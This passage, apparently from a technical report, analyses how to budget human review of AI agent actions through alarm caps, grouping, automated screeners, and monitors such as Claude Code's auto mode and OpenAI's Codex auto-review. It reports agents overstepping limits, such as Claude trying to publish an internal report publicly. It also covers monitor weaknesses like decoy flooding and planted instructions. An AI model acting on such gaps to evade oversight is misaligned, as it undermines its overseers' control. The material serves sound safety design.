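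The disadvantage is that tokens go to whichever flagged cases come first. Twenty mildly suspicious cases arriving together at 9:00 can empty a full bucket. The next token takes six minutes to arrive, so a much worse case at 9:02 gets none. The designer can reduce this risk by requiring a higher expected saving as the bucket empties.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

None of these caps limits the share of alarms that are false. A cap of 100 alarms allows 100 false ones on a day with no harmful cases, and only 100 alarms on a day with 300 harmful cases. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false. A rule that keeps it at 10% would send very few alarms on the first day and could send more than 300 on the second. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) calls this resource management because it keeps the alarms worth reading as a set, though there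 may still be too many to read.

The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, needs a whole batch of cases before it can decide which ones should raise an alarm. Online methods decide case by case, using a p-value, which is the chance that a harmless case would score at least as high as this one. One of these methods, LORD, raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a threshold that varies by case. The sum of the thresholds used so far must not exceed the target rate multiplied by the number of alarms so far, or by one if there have been none. This works because a harmless case has at most a 2% chance of triggering an alarm when the threshold is 0.02, so the sum of the thresholds is a cautious estimate of the number of false alarms.

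In the following example, the target is 10% and the system spends half of its remaining allowance on each case.

| Case | Allowance left | Threshold | p-value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | No |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.1125 | 0.056 | 0.4 | No |

The first alarm adds nothing to the allowance, because the starting allowance already includes one alarm. The second adds 0.1. If ten more cases pass without an alarm, the threshold falls below 0.0001, and the system could miss a case that it would have flagged earlier.

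Practical versions use up their allowance more slowly, but *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) shows that they still almost stop detecting anomalies when anomalies are rare. The paper's remedy gives less weight to older alarms, which keeps the threshold above a minimum. With a target of 10%, a discount of 0.99 per case and a smoothing constant of 1, that minimum is 0.001. In the running example, this would produce about 10 false alarms a day even if there were no harmful cases. In the paper's simulations, the method kept finding rare anomalies, but its precision fell, and its tradeoff between precision and detection was about the same as that of a fixed threshold. Its advantage is that a designer can choose the target precision in advance without labelled examples.

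The guarantee depends on p-values that are correct and, in the basic version, independent. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) calculates them by comparing each new case with a reference set that it updates as cases arrive. This requires new harmless cases to resemble the old ones, which may stop being true when the agent gets a new model or kind of task. Independence is also doubtful, because consecutive steps of one task tend to have similar scores. A correction handles any form of dependence, but it makes the thresholds almost ten times stricter after 10,000 cases. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (2024) reviews methods that detect more by testing in batches or delaying decisions. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) improves detection within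 the online setting.

For rare harms, the bigger obstacle is the detector. The strict threshold flags 7 harmful and 93 harmless cases a day, so 93% of its alarms are false. To cut that share to 10% while still flagging the 7 harmful cases, the detector would have to raise less than one false alarm a day, which means a false alarm rate more than 100 times lower. Until the detector is that good, limiting the number of alarms is more practical.

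### Alarm limits in industrial control rooms

Published guidance for chemical plants limits how many alarms an operator should receive. The main references are the guide EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024), and the standard ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarizes the limits from both, using the earlier edition of EEMUA 191. In normal operation, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes on average, and an average above two every ten minutes is poor. No ten-minute period should have more than 10 alarms. An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds that limit and ends when it drops below five in ten minutes. The system should spend less than 1% of its time in flood.

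The average is based on how long an operator needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. A token bucket could enforce both the average and the peak. If it gained one token every 10 minutes and held at most 9, it would allow no more than 10 alarms in any 10 minutes and 57 in any 8 hours.

An article in Chemical Engineering gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage. That is 96 in eight hours, slightly below the running example's 100. The article also calls for more research on operators to validate the published targets. Someone who only reviews agent actions may manage more alarms than someone who is also running a plant, so these figures can't replace a measured attention budget.

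Plants also treat these limits as targets for improving the alarm system, and they don't discard alarms that exceed them. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms accounted for 85% of all alarm activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company cut the average alarm rate by 26% by removing a quarter of its alarms and changing another 15%. Someone designing a deference trigger should likewise look for a few rules that cause most of the false alarms before relying on a cap, because under a cap those rules would keep using up the allowed alarms.

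### Why a cap needs headroom

The strict threshold produces an average of 100 alarms a day, exactly the attention budget. If alarms arrive independently at an average of *λ* a day, the number on a given day follows a Poisson distribution, and

P(more than *C* alarms) = 1 − Σ e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!, summing over *k* from 0 to *C*.

The table applies this to a cap of 100. For groups of five, it treats each group as one arrival that brings five alarms.

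| Average alarms a day | How they arrive | Days with more than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Independently | 47% |
| 80 | Independently | 1.3% |
| 80 | In groups of five | 13% |
| 60 | In groups of five | 1.2% |

If alarms average 100 a day, they exceed the cap on nearly half of all days. Reducing the average to 80 nearly eliminates the overflow if alarms are independent. But agent alarms often come in groups, for example when one faulty tool affects several tasks, and the average may then have to be as low as 60.

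In an extreme case of clustering, alarms at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, exceeded any realistic amount of headroom. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that operators there usually dealt with 300 to 400 alarms a day, but got 8,500 in one 12-hour shift during an incident.

Leaving headroom also means missing some harmful cases, because a lower average number of alarms requires a stricter threshold. In the running example, interpolating between the measured loads gives about 6.4 harmful cases among 80 alarms a day, compared with 7 among 100. The stricter threshold would therefore lose about 0.6 harmful cases a day. Keeping the average at 100 would lose about half as many, 0.3 a day, if the roughly 4 alarms that overflow each day were dropped at random. If alarms come in groups of five, about 9 a day overflow and the two losses are roughly equal. Headroom is worth more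 when harmful cases themselves come in groups, because overflow then happens on the days when reviewers are most needed.

A designer can largely avoid this problem by keeping the 20 weakest alarms on a waiting list. On a normal day, reviewers reach them after the other 80. On a busy day, stronger alarms take their places. This works only if these alarms can wait several hours.

### When a true alarm arrives in a busy hour

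A cap limits workload reliably, but it can drop a true alarm. Suppose a faulty update produces 60 false alarms in an hour, and one true alarm arrives at a random moment in that hour. The token bucket described earlier starts with 20 tokens and gains 10 over the hour, so it can let through about 30 of the 61 alarms.

If the system drops any alarm that arrives when the bucket is empty, it has about an even chance of losing the true alarm. It ignores the alarm's score, so it can suppress an alarm even for an obviously dangerous case. The agent then takes its fallback action.

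Delaying the excess alarms keeps the true one. If reviewers clear 12 alarms an hour, they need about five hours for all 61, and the true alarm might wait that long. That delay may be acceptable for an unsent email, but not for an agent that has to respond to an outage. Delay works only for temporary surges. If 110 alarms arrive each day and reviewers handle 100, the backlog grows by 10 a day.

With displacement, a new alarm replaces the weakest one still waiting. An alarm with an expected saving of 18 would displace one with a saving of 0.3, so the true alarm stays in the queue if it ranks well above the false ones. Displacement discards the cases with the least to gain from review, but it depends entirely on the ranking, so a harmful case that looks routine would be among the first discarded. An attacker who knows this could also fill the queue with high-scoring decoys.

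The team could reserve 20 of its 100 places for the most severe types of action, such as deleting databases or changing access rights, whatever their score. If these alarms arrive independently at an average of 10 a day, they will exceed the 20 places on about one day in 600, whereas they would exceed 10 places on about 42% of days. Severe cases that don't fit can still compete for the other places.

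With a reserve, ordinary alarms may overflow while reserved places stay empty. The team can release unused places near the end of the day if it keeps enough for a late severe case. The reserve also stops working if too many types of action qualify for it. Under the IChemE Safety Centre's listed limits, only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority. A much larger share is a sign that either the plant is very unsafe or its engineers have assigned the priorities wrongly.

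## Grouping related alarms into one decision

Grouping keeps reviewers within their attention budget by letting one decision cover many alarms, whereas a cap does so by leaving some out. Grouping suits alarms like the one that went off 921 times in a week at the petrochemical plant, because someone who has understood it once gains little from judging it 920 more times.

In the running example, the loose threshold raises 509 alarms a day, 9 of them true. Suppose three faults cause 450 of the false alarms, and the system sorts these into two groups of 200 and one of 50. Reviewers open 10 alarms from each group and all 59 remaining alarms, for a total of 89 a day. They see all 9 harmful cases and, if they still catch 90% of them, stop 8.1 a day, compared with 6.3 at the strict threshold. The gain shrinks if true alarms end up inside the large groups.

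### Removing repeats

The simplest method removes exact repeats. In one version, which security teams call throttling, the first alarm reaches the analyst and the system attaches to it any copies that follow within a set period. The pipeline in *S-DAPT-2026* (2026) removes repeats first and then clusters the remaining alarms within a time window. Repeats are worth removing even when each takes seconds to dismiss, because clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats.

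Exact matching misses duplicates that differ only in details that don't matter. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a large internet company where the same fault on two servers produces two different alerts. The paper's system replaces identifiers such as server names with a placeholder before it compares alerts. Applying this method to an AI agent needs care, because deleting a test database and deleting the production database look identical once a placeholder hides the name.

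AlertGuardian also filters out alerts that keep going off whether or not anything is wrong. To find them, it adds an artificial alert to every minute of the record and looks for real alerts that nearly always occur alongside it. It cut alerts by 93.8% to 95.5% in four of the company's services. Those percentages measure only how many alerts the system removed, so we can't tell from them how many true alarms were lost.

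### Grouping by time and shared attributes

Alarms from one incident usually come close together and involve the same machine or account. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (Eckhoff, Flydal and colleagues, 2025) links each alert to the most recent one with the same network address or username, if the two are close enough in time. Alerts connected by a chain of links form a group. In a test on 2.66 million alerts from a simulated company network, purity (the share of a group's alerts that belong to the same attack step) was 82%, compared with 30% for grouping by time alone.

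Most of that difference came from a single attack that stole data through the network's address lookups. Without it, purity was 99.9% and 95.7%. The researchers also set the time limits separately for each type of attack, which a designer can't do for an attack nobody has seen. A chain can also join unrelated alarms through something they share, such as a proxy server, so the researchers suggest ignoring such values. A service account that many agents use would cause the same problem.

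Reviewing the largest groups of alarms first is a poor way to find rare harms. *CT0* (2026) tested this approach on alerts from the same simulated network, grouped by machine, alert type and five-minute window, with a limit on how many groups an analyst could open each hour. Ranking by size selected 42.4% of the groups that contained attack alerts, compared with 27.3% for a keyword rule and at most 7.8% for the AI models tested. But it found only 25 of 48 attack stages, while two of the models found 30. A likely reason is that one noisy scan accounts for 1.7 million of the alerts, whereas an attacker running commands on a server accounts for 25.

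### Clustering by similarity

The same alarm can be harmless in one situation and dangerous in another. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) groups security events by what happened just before them. A neural network learns to predict each event from up to ten earlier events on the same device, and in the process learns which of those earlier events matter. The system then clusters events whose relevant histories are similar. An analyst rates the risk of ten events from each cluster, and the system applies the rating to later events that match.

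The data covered 10.5 million events from 20 organisations over five months. In the first month, 94% of two million events fell into 1,642 clusters. Opening ten events from each cluster, plus the roughly 111,000 events that fitted no cluster, cut the analysts' work by 93.6%. Over the remaining months, the reduction was 90.5%. The table compares this with simpler methods on the same data.

| Method | Cut in workload | Events rated too low |
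|---|---|---|
| Throttling repeats for 15 minutes | 49.8% | 0.79% |
| Throttling repeats for a day | 87.8% | 1.34% |
| Matching an event and its history exactly | 75.7% | 0.01% |
| DeepCASE | 90.5% | Under 0.001% |

Part of the gap may come from how each method rated its groups. Throttling gave a group the most common risk level among its members, while exact matching gave it the highest. A designer can adopt the second rule without extra work.

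Of the six million events DeepCASE classified automatically, it rated 47 too low. That share is tiny partly because most of the events were harmless. Among the roughly 35,000 with at least medium risk, it rated 44 too low, or about one in 800. It rated 35 of the 47 as informational, so no analyst would have seen them, and these included the first sign of a known backdoor. But it never rated a confirmed attack event below high risk. The test took analysts' decisions from existing records, so it didn't measure how carefully people would judge clusters day after day.

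### Linking alarms by cause

The most ambitious approach looks for what produced the alarms. Julisch (2003), in *Clustering intrusion detection alarms to support root cause analysis*, estimated that a few root causes produce about 90% of alarms. At the company that uses AlertGuardian, for example, scheduled night-time restarts set off a surge of alerts every day. Dacier and Julisch (2003), in *Method, computer program element and a system for processing alarms*, describe replacing specific values with general ones until many alarms match, investigating the cause, and then filtering future alarms from it. The 90% estimate doesn't measure how many true alarms a filter would remove.

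Fixing the cause is better than filtering the alarms. A filter written for one harmless cause can stay in place after the cause has gone, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that such exclusions accumulate and persist in detection rules. It cites measurements from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 49% of the alerts correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business reason, and 0.01% came from real attacks, or about 2 to 13 a day. A filter for the legitimate activity could remove one of those attack alerts if it were even slightly too broad. A person should approve each standing filter and give it an expiry date. Engineers accepted only 375 of the 1,174 alert rule changes that AlertGuardian proposed.

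*GraphWeaver* (2024) describes a Microsoft system that handles billions of alerts and links related ones into incidents. Customer feedback and manual checks indicated that 99% of its links were correct. The number of incidents containing a single alert fell by 7%. Large groups can still contain wrong merges at that accuracy. Joining 200 alarms takes at least 199 links, and if each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is an 86% chance that at least one is wrong.

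Some alarms shouldn't join any group. In the simulated telephone-network faults of *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (2026), 47% of alarms were unrelated to any fault the simulation introduced. A method that assigned every alarm to a fault would group nearly half of them wrongly. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 119 publications and found that researchers test most linking methods on public benchmarks, with little evidence from working security teams. It also notes that one method shrank its graphs of system activity by 97.5%, but that such summaries can hide rare attack paths.

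### Choosing a representative and reopening a group

A reviewer needs to see something that represents the group. *Carbon Filter* (2024) uses the centre of each cluster of similar commands. This most typical member quickly shows a reviewer what the group is about, but it is also the least likely to reveal that some members were grouped wrongly. DeepCASE's analysts look at a sample instead. A summary can also help. The one in *A Unified Framework for Intelligent Cyber Attack Detection and Alert Correlation* (2026) replaces hundreds of log entries and shows both rare and frequent sequences of alerts. For agent actions, a reasonable display would show a typical member, the most severe member and a list of everything the actions would affect.

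Groups can also gain new alarms after the reviewer has judged them. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence about which additions matter. They scored alerts in eight datasets and measured the chance that a true alert outranks a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking alerts by their own severity scored 0.72 on average, while ranking them by the number of different alert types on the same machine within about an hour scored 0.87. A faulty program tends to repeat one kind of alert, while a multi-step attack sets off several kinds.

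Scores based on the number or variety of nearby alerts performed worse when they could use only earlier alerts. A reviewer who clears a group early can't see the later alerts either. Eckhoff and colleagues give the example of repeated failed password attempts, which become much more interesting if the same user then logs in from a suspicious location.

A group should raise a new alarm when a member is more severe than any the reviewer saw, or when it involves a new kind of action, target or destination. It is also sensible to reopen a group that has grown to, say, ten times its size at the time of the decision, and to let every decision expire after a fixed period. Each reopening uses some of the reviewer's limited attention, so the categories of action, target and destination can't be too narrow; if every new filename counts as a new target, for example, grouping saves no work.

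Reviewers should also be able to correct the grouping. The system in *FIXME* (2021) asks engineers whether a grouping is right and uses their yes-or-no answers to split or merge groups.

### Approving a whole plan

When an agent presents a plan, the user makes one decision about a group of actions that haven't happened yet. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single prompts. Many of the plan rejections probably concern quality, so the gap doesn't show that people review plans better for safety.

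A plan also gives the user more to object to. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each action, they would reject 39% of plans with about 16 actions (1 − 0.97¹⁶), without looking at any action more carefully. To compare the safety of plans and single prompts, a team would have to put the same harmful step in each and measure how often users stop it.

As with other groups, a decision about a plan may need to be reopened, because the agent may depart from what the user approved. In an incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Approval of the upload shouldn't cover the new destination. Claude Code's automated check blocked the attempt to publish and asked the user.

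A standing permission groups actions more loosely, since it covers future actions that nobody has described. About 62% of Claude Code users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses prompts. When the automated check is on, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so those commands still go through the check.

Even a single command can amount to a group of actions. In another incident, Claude tried to stop processes in about two thousand separate units of running software at once. A designer should count the things each action affects as well as the number of actions.

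### One harmful case in a group of 200

Suppose one of the 9 true alarms in the running example ends up in a group of 200. The reviewer opens 10 at random and approves the group if none looks harmful. The harmful case has a 10 ÷ 200 = 5% chance of being among those 10, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of recognising it if it is. The reviewer therefore stops it 4.5% of the time, compared with 20% when reviewing all 509 alarms individually.

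Grouping can still be better overall, because it helps with the other eight true alarms. If *m* of the 9 true alarms fall into the groups of 200, reviewers see about 9 − 0.95*m* harmful cases a day. They see 7 with the strict threshold, so grouping shows them more harmful cases if there are one or two wrong merges a day, but fewer if there are three.

A sample is more likely to reveal harm when a group contains several harmful cases. With 10 among the 200, the chance of seeing at least one is 41%. In DeepCASE's data, 14.5% of clusters mixed risk levels, and these held a third of all clustered events. Van Ede and colleagues calculated that opening ten members was enough to rate a mixed cluster cautiously 84.5% of the time on average, but reaching 95% required opening 95 members. When harm is rare, a wrongly merged group is most likely to contain a single harmful case, which is also the hardest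 to find.

The table compares remedies for a group of 200 with one harmful member. It assumes that 15 of the 200 actions are irreversible.

| Rule | Alarms opened | Chance of seeing the harmful case |
|---|---|---|
| Ten at random | 10 | 5% |
| Five most unusual, five at random | 10 | 100% if it is among the five most unusual, otherwise 2.6% |
| Ten groups of 20, one opened in each | 10 | 5% |
| Ten groups of 20, ten opened in each | 100 | 50% |
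| All irreversible actions, ten of the others at random | 25 | 100% if it is irreversible, otherwise 5.4% |

Showing unusual members first takes no extra time, and it beats a random sample if the harmful case has even a modest chance of standing out. However, Uetz and colleagues found that rarity alone was an unreliable sign of danger. Rarity measured over a day scored 0.99 in a dataset where 1% of alerts were true, but 0.40 in one where 3% were. Their test ranked whole streams of alerts, so it is only indirect evidence about members of one group. Keeping some random picks protects against missing harmful cases that look ordinary, including those an attacker has disguised.

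Limiting group size reduces the damage from a mistaken approval, which releases 20 actions instead of 200, but it doesn't improve the odds of catching the mistake unless reviewers open more alarms. Limiting how much a group's members can differ does more to prevent wrong merges. Carbon Filter stops a cluster from growing once its members are too far from the centre, so an unusual command is more likely to stay outside.

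Never merging irreversible actions gives the strongest protection where a mistake does the most harm, provided the system can recognise them. A command that runs a script may not show that the script deletes files. The rule also takes more reviewer time. If both large groups in the running example contain 15 irreversible actions, reviewers open 119 alarms a day instead of 89, which is over budget. Opening 3 of the other members in each group instead of 10 reduces the total to 98. It also lowers the chance of seeing a reversible harmful case in a large group from 5.4% to 1.6%, which is acceptable if the team can detect and undo the damage later.

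## Screening alarms automatically and escalating in tiers

Grouping saves work only on alarms that resemble each other. A screener, an automated check that either clears an alarm or passes it on, can reduce the number of one-off alarms that people have to read. The trigger and the screener form a cascade. The trigger uses little compute and runs on every case, the screener uses more and runs only on the cases the trigger flags, and people review the alarms the screener passes on.

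*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype built by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. It sent each action that a coding agent was about to take to a small model, which approved about 90% of them as routine and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack.

A cascade saves money because few cases reach the expensive check. Suppose the cheap check costs 1 unit per case and the expensive one costs 50. In the running example, using the expensive check on all 10,000 cases would cost 500,000 units, while a cascade that uses it only on the 509 alarms would cost 10,000 + 509 × 50 = 35,450. The first check can cost almost nothing if it is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal state a model has already computed. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), combining probes with language-model classifiers can reduce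 errors as well as cost.

### What the screener adds to the running example

Suppose a screener checks the loose threshold's 509 alarms and passes on 95% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Reviewers then get about 59 alarms a day, of which 8.55 are harmful and 50 are harmless. That is within their attention budget, so they catch 90% of the harmful ones.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | Loose threshold with screener |
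|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms reaching reviewers | 509 | 100 | 59 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 7% | 15% |
| Harmful cases never flagged | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful cases the screener clears | – | – | 0.45 |
| Harmful cases reviewers let through | 7.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Harmful cases caught | 1.8 | 6.3 | 7.7 |

The screener suppresses about one true alarm every two days, but reviewers catch 1.4 more harmful cases a day than under the strict threshold. In 2025 research on monitoring AI agents, people who reviewed only pre-flagged cases likewise did better than people who reviewed everything.

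The gain vanishes if the screener passes too few harmful cases or too many harmless ones. If it passes a share *s* of the harmful cases, reviewers catch 9 × *s* × 0.9 a day, which equals the strict threshold's 6.3 when *s* is 78%. With 8.55 harmful cases reaching them, reviewers have to catch at least 74% to match the strict threshold. Their catch rate would fall below that at about 154 alarms a day, based on interpolation between the measured rates at 100 and 200 alarms, so the screener has to clear at least 71% of the harmless alarms.

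At 59 alarms a day, the reviewers have room for about 40 more, so the designer can let the screener pass more alarms to them. Suppose the screener passed 18% of harmless alarms instead of 10%, and this raised the share of harmful ones passed to 98%. Reviewers would then get 99 alarms and catch 7.9 harmful cases a day.

### Misses that the trigger and the screener share

The margin between a 95% pass rate and 78% is less safe than it seems, because the cascade's whole advantage comes from 2 of the 9 harmful cases that the screener receives. The strict threshold would also flag the other 7. The trigger scored the 2 cases that the strict threshold would miss as only mildly suspicious, and a screener that relies on the same evidence will tend to give them low scores too. If it passes the 7 obvious cases and clears the 2 subtle ones, its pass rate is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, and the cascade catches no more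 than the strict threshold does.

The trigger never flags the tenth harmful case, so the screener never receives it and the overlap does no further damage there. The screener's performance matters most on cases that only the loose threshold flags, and a test set full of obvious attacks won't measure that.

A second check is most useful when it has information the first one lacked. Running a larger model on the same text may correct careless mistakes, but it can't recover a fact that the text leaves out.

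### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic built auto mode in tiers. Claude Code first lets through tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, along with actions covered by the user's narrower permission rules. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

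The classifier's first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage reads the same material and reasons before deciding. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage and for the full pipeline.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
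| Attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces false alarms about twentyfold but misses more of the harmful actions. Of the actions the first stage flags, it passes on to reviewers 89% of the overreaching ones (83 ÷ 93.4) and 5% of the harmless ones. At those rates, reviewers in the running example would get about 32 alarms a day and catch 7.2 harmful cases, compared with 6.3 under the strict threshold. However, the 89% comes from only about 49 flagged actions, and its 95% interval of roughly 76% to 94% includes the break-even point of 78%.

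In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

The classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because web pages and files can contain planted instructions. Including this material made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the actions gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

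Neither stage reads tool results, so if an agent cancels a job the user never named, neither can check whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up. A separate probe does read tool results and warns the agent when they seem to contain planted instructions, but it can't block anything.

Anthropic has since given the classifier more facts about the agent's surroundings. It now checks, for instance, whether code is going to a public or private destination and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, changes like these helped reduce the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Those attacks are more malicious than what Claude does unprompted, so the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

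Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Until then, no person is involved in this cascade unless Claude asks the user about a block. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate twenty false blocks, so false alarms rarely cause the switch unless they cluster, which can happen when an agent keeps retrying the same action. Harmful actions that the classifier allows don't count toward either limit.

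The number of blocks is a poor measure of how well the classifier works. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Gusto would have to examine the blocked actions to know whether the classifier had prevented any harm.

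### Serious harm in automatic and manual sessions

The main evidence from real use is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of the harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The percentages count unrequested harm at severity 7 or above. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

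Users chose auto mode themselves because it was not yet the default, so the comparison was not randomized. Some users choose manual approval for riskier work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, checks each step by hand when Claude is working on production infrastructure, where mistakes do the most damage. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review them well. Session length may bias the comparison the other way. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default, so an auto mode session may include more actions that could go wrong.

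The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose 63 of every 10,000 sessions contain serious harm in either mode, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 sessions in total under manual approval and 2,625 under auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the modes are equally safe. Anthropic drew the sessions only from accounts that let it use their data, and those accounts may differ from the rest.

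A better test would assign the default mode at random to a sample of accounts and compare serious harm across all their sessions, including those of people who later switched. The production data are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they don't show how much of the gap auto mode caused. The experiment with 1,053 testers compared people and the classifier on the same commands, but in a prepared workspace.

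### OpenAI's reviewer and its internal monitoring

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode, described in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts the files it can change and blocks network access. When it tries to act outside the sandbox, a separate agent decides whether to allow the action, so the trigger is a boundary rather than a score.

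For example, of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox and asked to take the other 720 outside it. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions instead of 3.

The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. The 0.9% it denied may not all be false alarms, because users approve most requests and may have been wrong to approve some of these.

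On synthetic tests, the agent denied 90.3% of actions where Codex went beyond its instructions and 99.3% of actions prompted by planted instructions to run malicious code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses not serious enough to block. These rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real overreaching actions, because the test cases differ.

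OpenAI and Anthropic show the second model different information. OpenAI's reviewing agent reads tool results and the main agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts itself, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. This lets it check where a file name or job number came from, but a misleading web page or explanation that fooled the main agent might fool it too. Codex ends its current turn after three denials in a row, or after 10 in the last 50 reviews. Counting only recent reviews makes the limit less sensitive to session length than Claude Code's limit of 20 total denials.

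Harmful actions inside the sandbox raise no alarm, so neither the reviewing agent nor the user sees them for review, and a better reviewing agent would not help. OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox when it produces too many routine requests, but warns against broad exceptions such as allowing every command that starts with "python", which can remove the boundary altogether.

OpenAI also monitors its own agents for signs that they are pursuing something other than their instructions. In March 2026, LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* reported that a model was reading the actions and reasoning of the company's internal coding agents. By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed four automated layers (activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation),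 followed by a human response.

Some monitoring runs while an agent continues to work. This doesn't slow the agent down, but it may be too late to stop a command that does immediate damage. OpenAI's monitoring for outside developers can stop a conversation when it finds a possible problem, but *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions because the monitoring can miss things.

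### Breast-cancer screening

None of these companies has published a randomised trial of its screener with a long follow-up. There is such a trial in breast-cancer screening, where positives are rare and misses can be counted. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10 and one read the rest, with the software marking suspicious areas.

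The software sent about 90% of examinations to one radiologist instead of two. That reduces the average number of readings per examination from 2 to about 1.1, and measured reading work fell by 44%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%.

The researchers followed the women for two years to find out whether the AI group had fewer missed cancers, since finding more cancers doesn't show this. They counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

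| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end of that interval is below the 20% increase the researchers had decided in advance to accept, so the trial shows that AI support was not much worse. The trial doesn't establish that AI support prevented interval cancers, although the AI group also had fewer large and aggressive ones.

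The share of cancers found at screening rose mostly because radiologists found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 11. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still help, but some may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every woman's mammogram. The trial therefore supports using a screener to decide how much attention each case gets, but gives only indirect support for leaving some cases without human review. ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI and radiologists read the same examinations, is the closest test of that. AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, with a 95% interval from 93% to 104%.

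A designer could copy MASAI by having reviewers spend five minutes on each of the 59 alarms that the screener passes to them and 20 seconds on each of the 450 that it clears. This would take about 7.4 of the team's eight reviewer-hours a day. But only one in a thousand of the cleared alarms would be harmful, so reviewers would soon expect to find nothing. The 20-second checks, which take 2.5 of those hours, are worthwhile only if seeded tests show that reviewers still catch harmful alarms when they are this rare.

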